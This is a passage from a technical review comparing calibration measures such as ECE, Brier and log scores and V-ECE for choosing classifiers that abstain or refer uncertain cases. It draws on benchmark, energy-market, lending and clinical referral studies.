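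Ten classifiers is a small sample, though. If the two measures were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the sweep one time in 16. The reference also came from fitted curves in which accuracy always rises with confidence, and the sweep is built on the same assumption. Model E breaks that assumption because it is less accurate at 0.96 confidence than at 0.94, so the sweep would reject two bins, fall back on one and measure an error of zero. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements.

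In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues asked how many cases a tester needs to show that a model is miscalibrated, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting an error of 2%, close to Model B's 2.3% on this measure, took more than 10,000 cases with either method. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026, *V-ECE*) ran a larger comparison on 176 two-class models, eight for each of 22 data sets. They trained a separate program to predict the true frequency behind each reported probability, then drew three sets of new outcomes for each model from the predicted frequencies, so the true error was known exactly. The test sets had between about 950 and 9,600 cases, and the median true ECE was 0.012.

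| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true ECE | Share of tests with an estimate above the true ECE | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 85% |
| ECE, 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 | 75% | 81% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 84% |
| Kernel ECE | 2.20 | 97% | 74% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 78% |

Smooth ECE and kernel ECE replace the bins with weighted averages over nearby confidences, and in this test both overestimated the error by more than binning did. Ordinary ECE looks better in the last column. Its estimates were usually too high, but it ranked 85% of the pairs correctly by calibration error and picked the best-calibrated of the eight models 59% of the time, against 32% for V-ECE. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all the models on a data set doesn't change their order.

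### Rankings that depend on the bins

Earlier studies had found much less stable rankings. In 2019, Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on one image classifier, using between 10 and 50 bins. The average rank correlation between different numbers of bins was 0.37 for measures with equal-width bins and 0.59 for measures with equal-count bins, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

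They also ranked the eight methods by 32 versions of calibration error, which differed in the type of bin, the classes included and whether the gaps were squared. Six of the eight came first on at least one version. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single fitted number, came first on ordinary ECE but fifth when the only change was to use equal-count bins.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, plotted ECE against error rate for BiT, a family of ImageNet classifiers, after temperature scaling. The points lay close to a straight line, but the number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down, and so whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

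Their explanation is that the noise in ECE depends on accuracy, because a bin's observed accuracy varies most when its true accuracy is near one half. In the 1,000-case example, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time has an expected ECE of 0.029, while one that is right 70% of the time has 0.045. Adding bins increases the noise for both, but more for the less accurate model, so with enough bins the more accurate models look better calibrated whether or not they are. Large test sets don't remove the problem. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 images and, for their main results, 100 equal-count bins. At 80% accuracy, noise alone could produce an ECE of up to 0.016, and several of their recalibrated BiT models had ECEs between 0.018 and 0.031.

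This also helps explain why the rankings held up better for Berta and colleagues. They compared models on the same data set, whereas Minderer and colleagues warn that the problem is worst when accuracies differ widely.

Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at ECE and accuracy together, and they checked which matters more when a model can abstain. They compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower cost at every abstention rate up to 70%. But they compared the models at fixed abstention rates, so which cases each model accepted depended only on the order of its confidences. Overconfidence that left this order unchanged could not have affected the result, although it would affect a gate with a threshold of 1 − a.

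Lu and colleagues later tested whether truthful calibration errors avoid the reversal. They trained a small image classifier 40 times on different subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, and saved copies throughout training. They temperature-scaled each copy and measured its calibration on 5,000 test images, using from 5 to 2,000 bins. At 2,000, each bin holds only two or three images. Under ordinary ECE, the relation between calibration error and error rate reversed as the number of bins changed, and squaring the gaps didn't prevent this. Under their corrected confidence error, and under a truthful error that checks each class separately, more accurate copies had lower calibration error whatever the number of bins.

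Some of that stability follows from how the truthful error is defined. A calibrated model's expected truthful error is a proper score divided by the number of cases, whatever the bins, and real miscalibration adds little to it. Suppose a model is right on 70% of cases and overconfident by 0.01 on all of them. With 5,000 cases and five bins, the overconfidence adds about a fifth as much to the corrected error as any calibrated model of that accuracy would have. With 2,000 bins, it adds about one two-thousandth as much. The experiment shows that the truthful errors rank nearly calibrated models consistently, but with many bins the ranking mostly reflects predictive quality, and a tester can get that ranking directly from a proper score.

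Language models often state only a few round numbers as their confidence, which causes a different problem with bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. Most of its stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly could move a large share of the answers into another bin. A tester can avoid this by giving each stated value its own bin, which also keeps overconfidence at one value from cancelling underconfidence at another.

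### What the remedies leave unsolved

Equal-count bins spread the noise more evenly and put more bins where confidences are common. They still have noise and cancellation within each bin.

Debiasing subtracts an estimate of the noise. Meteorologists developed the method, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning. For the squared version of ECE, a bin with nᵦ cases, observed accuracy aᵦ and average confidence pᵦ contributes

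(pᵦ − aᵦ)² − aᵦ(1 − aᵦ)/(nᵦ − 1)

weighted by its share of the cases. In the opening example, the first term averages 0.00135 over the bins, and the second subtracts the same amount on average. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of cases needed then grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of in proportion to it. In the tests by Berta and colleagues, the debiased estimate had a median ratio to the true squared error of 0.97 and was too high 45% of the time. But the correction does nothing about cancellation. Applied to the bin with confidences of 0.91 and 0.99, it would still give zero on average.

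V-ECE estimates calibration error without bins. It splits the test cases into five parts and uses four of them to train a program that predicts, at each confidence, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. On the fifth part, it averages p − y over the cases predicted to be overconfident and y − p over those predicted to be underconfident. It repeats this with each part held out in turn. A wrong prediction can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate is never above the true ECE, apart from a small effect of rounding negative estimates up to zero. A high V-ECE is therefore good evidence that a model is miscalibrated, but a low one doesn't give an operator the upper limit on the error needed to certify a gate.

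Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator of ECE can be free of bias. If a model always reports 0.5 and is right with probability q, its ECE is |q − 0.5|. Any estimate computed from n outcomes has an expected value that is a polynomial in q. Polynomials are smooth, but |q − 0.5| has a corner at q = 0.5, so the expected value can't equal the ECE for every q.

Cumulative differences are another way to avoid bins. The tester sorts the cases by confidence, keeps a running total of p − y, divides it by the number of cases and plots it. The line rises where the model is overconfident and falls where it is underconfident. In 2020, Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues proposed using the line's greatest distance from zero as a calibration error. For the model that reports 0.91 and 0.99, the line falls to −0.02 halfway through and climbs back to zero, so the cancellation is visible. The greatest distance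 is also less noisy than ECE, averaging about 0.012 for the perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 cases, against 0.029 for ECE in 15 bins.

The plot is also useful for a gate, because the change in the line between the threshold and the end is the net gap that affects the gate cost. At a threshold of 0.98, the line changes by 0.02. The reports imply a gate cost of 0.015, and adding 0.02 gives the true cost of 0.035. But the line can stay close to zero even when the true ECE is large, if overconfidence and underconfidence alternate quickly enough.

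Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Trustworthy Deep Learning via Proper Calibration Errors*, use the square root of the Brier score as an upper limit on the common calibration errors, because a tester can estimate it without bins. For a single model, the limit is too loose to be very useful, as it was for Model B.

Differences between Brier scores are more informative. If a recalibration method never maps two different confidences to the same value, it leaves discrimination unchanged, so any change in the Brier score is a change in the squared calibration error. Gruber and Buettner recalibrated an image classifier by temperature scaling, then estimated the improvement from that same recalibration on test sets of different sizes. As the test set shrank, the estimates from common calibration errors drifted, while the estimate from the root Brier score remained steady. The difference in Brier scores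 measures how much a recalibration helped, but not how much miscalibration is left.

### The Brier score on the same 1,000 cases

The Brier score is a plain average over cases, so its expected value on a test of any size equals its long-run value. In the opening example, a right answer at a confidence of 0.90 has a penalty of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The long-run score is 0.090, and on 1,000 cases the standard error is 0.0076. The measured ECE varies slightly less from test to test, with a standard deviation of about 0.006, but its average is 0.029 when the true value is zero.

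A standard error of 0.0076 is large compared with the differences between the constructed models, whose scores run from 0.079 to 0.090. Testing two models on the same cases makes the standard error of their difference much smaller, because they share much of the chance variation. If A and C gave the same answers and differed only in confidence, C's advantage on 1,000 cases would be 0.0114 with a standard error of 0.0017, which is large enough to detect. B's advantage over A would be 0.0019 with a standard error of 0.0012, and would need about 1,700 cases to reach two standard errors.

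B's overconfidence is about as hard to detect. Correcting its reports from 0.97 to 0.94 improves the Brier score by 0.00054, with a standard error of 0.00035 on 1,000 cases. A larger test would detect the overconfidence, but it would also make it more certain that B's Brier score is better than A's, even though A should rank higher for a gate at 0.95.

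## Benchmark experiments on which measure picks the better decision-maker

Researchers can test how often a measure leads to the wrong choice of model in practice by ranking real models both by that measure and by the loss from decisions made with them, then comparing the two rankings. Schneider and colleagues did this for the common measures of confidence, after working out what perfect agreement between the rankings would require.

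### A criterion for agreement with decisions

They call a measure decision-aligned with a family of decisions if it ranks models exactly as their average cost over that family would, for some choice of weights. For a gate, the family contains one decision for each threshold. The formal condition is that, for any fixed set of outcomes, some strictly increasing function h satisfies

h(measure) = weighted average cost of the decisions

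for every possible set of reports. A model with a better value of the measure must then have a lower average cost, and two models with the same value must have the same average cost. The Brier and log scores meet this condition for decisions at a threshold, because each is a weighted average of decision losses.

ECE isn't aligned with the weighted average cost of the decisions, whatever the weights, and the reason is a lemma about additive costs. If each decision's cost is a sum over cases, as the gate cost is, then so is the weighted average, and changing one report changes only that case's term. Whether the change raises or lowers the average cost therefore can't depend on the model's other reports. The same must hold for any aligned measure, since it is a strictly increasing function of the average cost.

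Whether a change in one report raises or lowers ECE can depend on the other reports in its bin. Suppose a bin from 0.9 to 1 holds 20 cases, 19 of them right, and one report rises from 0.95 to 0.99. If the other 19 reports are all 0.95, the bin's gap grows from 0 to 0.002. If they are all 0.94, it shrinks from 0.0095 to 0.0075. With a gate at 0.97, the same rise switches that case from abstaining to acting. This lowers the loss by 0.03 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.97 if the answer is wrong, whatever the other reports are.

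The lemma also excludes the maximum calibration error, the AUC of confidence and the area under the risk-coverage curve. By the same reasoning, it excludes cutoff calibration error and the averaged two-bin error, which combine the gaps of many cases before taking the absolute value or square. This is compatible with the proof that ECE bounds the extra loss from miscalibration, because a bound on one model's extra loss doesn't determine how two models rank. A measure fails the criterion if there is a single counterexample, so the lemma doesn't show how often ECE ranks real models wrongly.

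### From yes-or-no decisions to abstention

Schneider and colleagues analyse abstention only for regression, where a model predicts a number. For classification they study a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. The rule is to treat if the reported probability f of disease is above c, where missing a sick patient costs 1 − c and treating a healthy one costs c. But two such decisions, one with c = a and one with c = 1 − a, add up to a two-class gate with an abstention cost of a:

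| Reported probability f | Total cost if positive | Total cost if negative | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to a | (1 − a) + a = 1 | 0 | answers "negative" |
| between a and 1 − a | a | a | abstains |
| above 1 − a | 0 | a + (1 − a) = 1 | answers "positive" |

These are the costs under Chow's rule, so the criterion and the lemma both apply to two-class gates. The sum also means that a two-class model's Brier score is its gate cost averaged evenly over all abstention costs from 0 to 0.5.

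With more than two classes, the criterion can't compare models that give different answers, because they are right on different cases and the criterion requires the same outcomes. The gate's loss, averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is then half the sum of the Brier score and the error rate. Model A's average loss is (0.09 + 0.10)/2 = 0.095. Damani and colleagues used the same sum as a training penalty.

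Schneider and colleagues want a measure to do more than meet the criterion, and they are nearly as critical of the standard proper scores as of ECE. They object to infinite weights at the extremes, which the log score has; to completely flat weights, which the Brier score has; and to weight on a single point, which plain accuracy puts at a threshold of 0.5. The log score puts the most weight where one of the two errors does almost no harm. Flat weights seem a defensible default when nobody knows how a model will be used, but they suit few gates because they count abstention costs between 0.45 and 0.50 as heavily as those between 0 and 0.05.

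Their own proper score for yes-or-no decisions weights the thresholds by a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 10, which peaks at c = 0.1. 90% of the weight lies between 0.033 and 0.364, a range in which missing a sick patient is between about 2 and 29 times as bad as a needless treatment. An operator can apply the same weights to a gate by treating a wrong answer as the disease and a human check as the treatment, with c as the penalty for abstaining. The score still covers too wide a range of thresholds to certify a gate at 0.95. It puts Model B ahead of Model A by about 0.004, although A's gate has the lower loss at that threshold.

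### Ten models on five data sets

For the main experiment, Schneider and colleagues trained ten kinds of two-class model, from logistic regression and random forests to transformers and an ensemble of neural networks, on five public data sets: bank marketing, heart disease, radar returns from the ionosphere, mushrooms and sonar. They split each data set into five parts, tested on each part in turn after training on the rest, and averaged the results. They repeated this with 100 random splits, each time ranking the ten models by each measure and by the cost of decisions at five thresholds drawn from their own weights.

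They compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed ones have a tau of −1. They interpret a tau of 0.8 as agreement on 80% of pairs, but without ties it means agreement on 90% (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). The table gives the median tau over the 100 repeats.

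| Data set | Log score | Brier score | ECE, ten bins | AUC of confidence | Area under risk-coverage curve | Their weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.38 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

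On all five data sets, the Brier and log scores ranked the models by decision quality more accurately than ECE did. Averaged over the data sets and ignoring ties, ECE identified the better decision-maker in about 69% of pairs, the Brier score in 79%, the log score in 80% and the weighted score in 85%.

The weighted score did better partly because the thresholds in the test came from the same weights as the score. To check this, Schneider and colleagues moved the peak of the test thresholds from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the score. The score's agreement fell slightly, but it remained among the best measures even at 0.9. Accuracy did well when the peak was at 0.5, as the theory predicts. In a smaller experiment with five models and more than two classes, the weighted score and the Brier score tied for first.

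The figures also varied considerably between repeats. On the sonar data, the middle 90% of results ran from 0.15 to 0.65 for ECE and from 0.32 to 0.65 for the Brier score. All 100 repeats reused the same data, so these ranges reflect random differences in how the data were split and would probably be wider if each repeat used fresh data.

Some operators have no fixed penalty for abstaining. If staff can check only a set number of cases a day, the gate has to act on a fixed share of cases, and its value depends on how many of those it gets right. The paper studies the equivalent problem of picking the k highest-scoring cases, where the total loss isn't a sum of separate losses for each case because each case's rank depends on the others. None of the standard measures is aligned with this task. If every answer is wrong, accuracy on the chosen cases is zero whatever the confidence scores are,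 but all the measures still vary with those scores.

In the experiment on this task, median tau ranged from −0.24 to 0.63 for the Brier score and from −0.29 to 0.43 for ECE. A score designed for the task had medians from −0.11 to 1.00, and on some data sets it did little better than the other two. The models mostly picked a few per cent of the cases or fewer. Schneider and colleagues suggest that nearly every model may have picked only positives, which would leave little difference between the models to rank. Gates usually act on a much larger share of cases.

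### Regression, wind power and loans

In the regression experiments, the model predicts a number and states a variance, which is its estimate of its own squared error. It answers when the variance is at most the abstention cost λ and otherwise abstains. A given answer costs its squared error. Here even the log score is a poor guide. If every λ above some small value ε has a weight proportional to 1/λ², a case with stated variance s and squared error e has an average cost proportional to

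log(s/ε) + e/s

Apart from constants, this is the log score of a Gaussian forecast. The log score therefore ranks regression models as if abstaining usually carried almost no penalty. Mean squared error has the opposite fault, because it ignores the stated variance and ranks models as if they had to answer every case.

On five regression data sets, the log score's median tau ranged from −0.48 for wine quality to 0.81 for the energy efficiency of buildings. ECE, in a version that checks how often prediction intervals contain the outcome, ranged from −0.08 to 0.44. The weighted score ranged from 0.33 to 0.92. The log score's negative result shows that a strictly proper score can rank models mostly in the wrong order when its weights are far from the costs in use. The result doesn't carry over directly to classifiers, because their log score has different weights.

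The first of three case studies concerned a Belgian wind farm selling electricity a day ahead. The operator bids an amount for each hour, earns the day-ahead price on it, and settles any difference from actual production at a balancing price that nobody knows in advance. The operator follows a published bidding rule and abstains if the forecast is too uncertain. Schneider and colleagues trained ten regression models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated what each would have earned in December. They then resampled the 31 days 100 times and compared the models' ranking by earnings with their ranking by each measure.

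| Measure | Median tau | Middle 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Log score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Weighted score for abstention | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Weighted score for picking the top cases | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

Schneider and colleagues describe only their own scores as having a stable positive agreement with earnings, but the ranges for those scores also include zero. A tau of 0.16 means that about 58% of pairs were in the right order, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. One month at one wind farm is weak evidence for any of these measures, though it shows that a good log score or a low ECE did not guarantee good bids.

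The other two studies used loan data. In the first, a lender decided whether to approve each application, with costs that depended on the size of the loan. The weighted score for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the lender's results, even though the real thresholds on one of the two data sets were far from its weights. In the second, an investor with a budget of 15,000 lent to the applicants with the highest predicted chance of repaying, and the score designed for picking top cases came second.

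Schneider and colleagues want benchmark papers to report weighted scores for at least two kinds of decision alongside the standard measures, and to state the weights.

### Raw and recalibrated systems at one abstention cost

Ferrer and Ramos tested their argument for proper scores on simulated data and on systems for speech, images and text. In one simulation, with 100,000 cases, an overconfident system had the same log score as a perfectly calibrated system tested on a harder version of the task, but a better Brier score. In another simulation, overconfidence left the error rate unchanged but increased the loss of a gate with an abstention penalty of 0.1.

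The tests on real systems bear more directly on abstention because their results include the cost of a gate with the same abstention cost, and therefore a threshold of 0.9. The table shows three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, before and after recalibration. Gate cost is divided by the cost of never acting, so a value above 1 means the gate is worse than sending every image to a person. The log score is relative to a system that ignores the image.

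| System | Relative gate cost | Relative log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepVgg-a2, recalibrated | 0.706 | 0.198 | 0.050 |
| RepVgg-a2, raw | 0.728 | 0.200 | 0.056 |
| Resnet-20, recalibrated | 0.784 | 0.243 | 0.016 |
| Vgg19, recalibrated | 0.804 | 0.247 | 0.046 |
| Resnet-20, raw | 0.918 | 0.266 | 0.103 |
| Vgg19, raw | 1.583 | 0.392 | 0.197 |

The log score ranks all six classifiers in the same order as the gate cost, while ECE misorders four of the 15 pairs. On CIFAR-10, an easier set of images in ten classes, the log score again matches the gate cost's order and ECE misorders three pairs. In all seven of these pairs, ECE ranks RepVgg-a2, the most accurate network, below a recalibrated version of a less accurate one. This is good evidence for using the log score to choose between classifiers, although it comes from only three kinds of network, each counted twice, and one abstention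 cost.

Ferrer and Ramos use two of the CIFAR-10 systems to argue that a miscalibrated system can be better than a calibrated one. The raw RepVgg-a2 has a better relative log score than the recalibrated Resnet-20 (0.092 against 0.101) but a worse ECE (0.032 against 0.008), and it makes about a third fewer errors. With the option to abstain, however, the two systems' relative gate costs are nearly equal, at 0.309 and 0.311. Recalibrating RepVgg-a2 lowers its gate cost to 0.239, so miscalibration had cancelled nearly all the benefit of the better network in this gate.

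The log score was a much worse guide to whether a gate was worth using at all. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, labelled film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four examples. Its relative log score was 1.073, worse than ignoring the review, and its ECE was 0.34. Either result would have been a reason to reject it, but its relative gate cost was 0.812, about a fifth lower than the cost of never acting.

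On news articles, with no examples, recalibration improved GPT-2's relative log score from 0.814 to 0.536 and its ECE from 0.184 to 0.037. But the relative gate cost rose from 1.009 to 1.014, so the gate was still slightly worse than never acting. In a speech-emotion system, recalibration improved the log score by only 3%, but the relative gate cost fell from 1.056 to 0.984, which made the gate slightly better than never acting.

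ECE could also be low when miscalibration did substantial harm. A two-class speaker-recognition system had an ECE of 0.002, which looks almost perfect, but recalibration cut its gate cost by 16%. In another such system, recalibration removed more than 99% of the log score, although the ECE of the system's confidence in its chosen answer had been only 0.018. ECE on its usual scale doesn't indicate how much harm a calibration error of a given size will do.

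### Putting cases in order and placing the threshold

Recalibration can help a gate a great deal, as it did with Vgg19. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that it did not improve selective classification, but they compared classifiers at fixed coverage, where only the order of the confidences matters.

They compare the real gate with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share A of all cases, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most A, and A/c when c is higher. The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the real gate's accuracy at the same coverage. At 60% coverage, the ideal accuracy for Models A, B and C is 1, and their gaps are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01. Model A has the largest gap despite its perfect calibration, because it gives every answer the same confidence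 and the gate can't rank them.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

1. Some outcomes are unpredictable from the input, so even the best possible classifier gets some accepted cases wrong.
2. The classifier gives worse answers than the best possible one.
3. Its confidence puts cases in the wrong order, so the gate accepts some hard cases ahead of easier ones.
4. A finite test set adds random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n cases.
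5. Training may have stopped short of the best fit, or the cases in use may differ from those in training.

They state that the gap is at most the sum of the five terms, but their formula for the second term needs a correction. The formula averages the difference between the chance that the model's answer is right and the chance that the true class is positive. If a classifier always answers "positive" and the true chance of a positive is 0.1, these two chances are equal and the second term is zero. The bound on the gap at 10% coverage is then 0.1, apart from sampling error, but the real gap is 0.9. The bound holds if the second term is instead the classifier's error rate on accepted cases minus that of the best possible classifier.

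Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences can't narrow the gap, because the 60% of cases with the highest confidence are the same cases as before, with the same accuracy. Histogram binning can even widen the gap, because it gives every case in a bin the same confidence, so the gate selects among them at random.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It never changes the chosen class, but with three or more classes it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 for one image and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. At a temperature of 1, the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second image now has the higher confidence. Such swaps occur only with a particular pattern of scores, and the improvements other researchers have measured are small.

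In their experiments on CIFAR-100 with three sizes of network, temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed it the most. The gap widened as the researchers corrupted the test images more severely. They then trained a small extra network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, which answers would be wrong. On CIFAR-100 its predictions were more accurate than those based on the classifier's own confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but only slightly better than those from the five-network average. An operator with labelled cases can use the same test to find out whether the cases can be ordered better.

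Recalibration does help a gate with a threshold of 1 − a, which has no fixed coverage. In the constructed example, it lowers Model B's gate cost at 0.95 without changing the order of the cases. For Vgg19, a real model, recalibration roughly halved the absolute gate cost, from 0.158 to 0.080, but barely changed the error rate. An operator could get much the same benefit without recalibrating by using labelled cases to find the threshold with the lowest gate cost, though neither method improves the order of the cases.

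### Summary measures of the risk-coverage curve

Researchers who compare confidence scores for abstention often reduce the risk-coverage curve to a single number, usually the area under the curve, which is the error rate on accepted cases averaged over all levels of coverage. An error's weight in this average depends on u, the share of cases ranked as more confident. The error counts at every coverage beyond u, with a weight of 1/coverage, so its total weight is −ln u. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one just inside the top 1% has a weight of 4.6.

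This emphasis suits an operator who fears confident mistakes and expects to act on only a small share of cases. It also makes the area depend heavily on a few errors near the top. Rabanser and Papernot describe a 2024 proposal by Traub and colleagues to reduce the emphasis by multiplying by coverage. In terms of errors, the new curve shows accepted wrong answers as a share of all cases, and the weight of an error becomes 1 − u, which is 0.5 in the middle and never more than 1. The area under this curve depends only on the error rate and the AUC of confidence:

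generalised area = error rate × accuracy × (1 − AUC) + (error rate)²/2

A second dispute is over how to account for the model's accuracy. A model that makes few errors has a small area under its risk-coverage curve even if its confidence is uninformative. In 2019, Geifman and colleagues therefore subtracted the area under the ideal gate's curve, which leaves the average of Rabanser and Papernot's gap. Others recommended using the AUC of confidence to remove the influence of accuracy. Critics answered that a higher AUC doesn't always come with better accuracy on accepted cases.

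A researcher comparing ways to compute confidence for the same classifier can reasonably remove accuracy from the measure, but a buyer choosing a whole system needs to include it. Suppose Model F is right on 99% of cases and reports a confidence of 0.99 on every case.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
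| Area minus that of the ideal gate | 0.095 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Generalised area | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gate cost at 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The AUC ranks F and A joint last, although F's gate has by far the lowest loss. This may also explain the AUC's tau of −0.38 on the mushroom data, where the area under the risk-coverage curve had a tau of 0.56. Over the five data sets in that experiment, the risk-coverage area had an average tau of 0.55, almost as high as the Brier score's 0.58.

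All three areas rank B above A, as the Brier score does. They use only the order of the confidences, so they can't reveal a badly placed threshold. If a developer changed Model C's confidences from 0.97 and 0.80 to 0.60 and 0.50, the areas and the AUC would stay the same, but the Brier score would rise from 0.079 to 0.197. With the gate at 0.95, the model would always abstain, and its cost would rise from 0.026 to 0.050.

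## Clinical studies of referral by confidence

In a medical gate, abstaining means referring the patient to a clinician. Most studies of such gates sort patients by the model's uncertainty, refer the most uncertain ones and measure performance on the rest. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* reports this for retinal photographs that may show diabetic eye disease. When the gate referred the most uncertain 20% of images, accuracy on the other 80% was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when it referred a random 20%. The most uncertain 20% must therefore have contained at least about 38% of the model's errors. This result is evidence that the model's uncertainty helps rank cases by their risk of error, but it doesn't test calibration.

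Studies of this kind often do not penalize referral. In a study of mental health conditions, *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, the researchers had no data on the clinician's accuracy. They assumed that the clinician was always right and scored the model only on the patients it kept, so the score did not penalize referring more patients. In a study of checking organ outlines for radiotherapy, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*, the researchers used validation data to choose an uncertainty threshold for each organ that would give the required sensitivity to outlines in need of revision. The study's "calibration plots" show sensitivity at each threshold, not agreement between probabilities and frequencies.

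Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning*, studied whether calibration matters for referral. Using data on diabetic eye disease, they varied the network's design, the method of estimating uncertainty and the amount of training data. They found a strong relationship between calibration and how well referral worked. But all three changes can also alter the order of the cases, so we can't conclude that better calibration caused better referral. When Rabanser and Papernot later improved calibration by temperature scaling, which barely affects the order, performance at fixed coverage hardly changed.

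### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) provide the best empirical case for a calibration measure in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. They used records and chest X-rays from intensive care patients at one US hospital, with 7,841 training cases, to predict which of 25 conditions each patient had. The conditions ranged in prevalence from 6% of patients, for a group of upper respiratory diseases, to 45%, for fluid and electrolyte disorders.

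One network used only the patient's records over time, and another used only the X-ray. Three more, MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra, combined both in different ways. The researchers trained each network five times from different random starts.

The gate referred patients by entropy, an uncertainty measure that is highest when the predicted risk is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no condition, entropy and confidence refer patients in the same order. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, which shows how well the predicted risk separates patients with the condition from those without it. As the gate referred more patients, they recalculated the AUC on those who remained, and they summarized the results in a single "selective" AUC. They did the same for the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

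They also calculated ECE for each condition separately on all patients, on only those who had the condition, and on only those who didn't. The table shows averages over the 25 conditions. For the last row, the researchers gave extra weight to patients with rare conditions during training.

| Model | ECE, all patients | ECE, patients with the condition | ECE, patients without it | AUC | Selective AUC |
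|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.014 | 0.604 | 0.143 | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-ray only | 0.094 | 0.547 | 0.057 | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MeTra | 0.023 | 0.555 | 0.116 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| DrFuse | 0.025 | 0.520 | 0.097 | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MedFuse | 0.021 | 0.492 | 0.089 | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse, reweighted | 0.049 | 0.084 | 0.065 | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Overall ECE was a poor guide to performance after referral. The records-only model had the best overall ECE and the worst selective AUC, while the reweighted MedFuse had the second-worst ECE and the best selective AUC. Ranking the six models by calibration error on patients with the condition gave nearly the same order as ranking them by selective AUC.

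Across conditions, higher calibration error on patients with the condition was also associated with lower selective AUC and a lower selective precision-recall area in all three combined models, with rank correlations significant at the 5% level. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that calibration on the rarer class gives early warning that referral will fail. The large difference between the two groups of patients didn't depend on the number of bins. As the number rose from 5 to 50, MedFuse's overall ECE grew from 0.019 to 0.033, but its error on patients with the condition stayed between 0.49 and 0.50.

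Overall ECE can hide a model's errors on a rare condition. Suppose 7% of patients have the condition and a model reports a 7% risk for everyone. It predicts "no" for every patient with a confidence of 0.93 and is right for 93% of them, so its ECE is zero. But it is wrong for every patient who has the condition, so its ECE among them is 0.93. Among patients without it, the ECE is 0.07. The records-only model came close to this on gastrointestinal bleeding, which affected 7% of patients. Its ECE was 0.006 overall, 0.916 among patients with bleeding and 0.069 among the rest.

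The constant 7% forecast is perfectly calibrated, so an error of 0.93 can't be a sign of miscalibration, although a hospital would want to know that a model misses nearly every case of bleeding. The separate ECE groups patients by their true condition, which nobody knows when the model makes its forecast. A forecast can match the frequencies within those groups only if it predicts every outcome with certainty. The measure mostly reflects how rare the condition is and how well the model recognizes it.

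### What a correlation across conditions can show

Referral by confidence tended to work worse, by this measure, on the conditions with larger errors. The correlation doesn't show that the errors were the cause, because the size of the errors and the performance of referral may both depend on how common the condition is. MedFuse's selective AUC was above its ordinary AUC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients, but for only one of the 16 rarer ones.

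Rarity would have this effect because, when a condition is rare, most predicted risks are close to zero, and the patients with a risk near 0.5 are among the most likely to have it. The gate refers these patients first, leaving a low-risk group in which the few remaining cases are hard to find.

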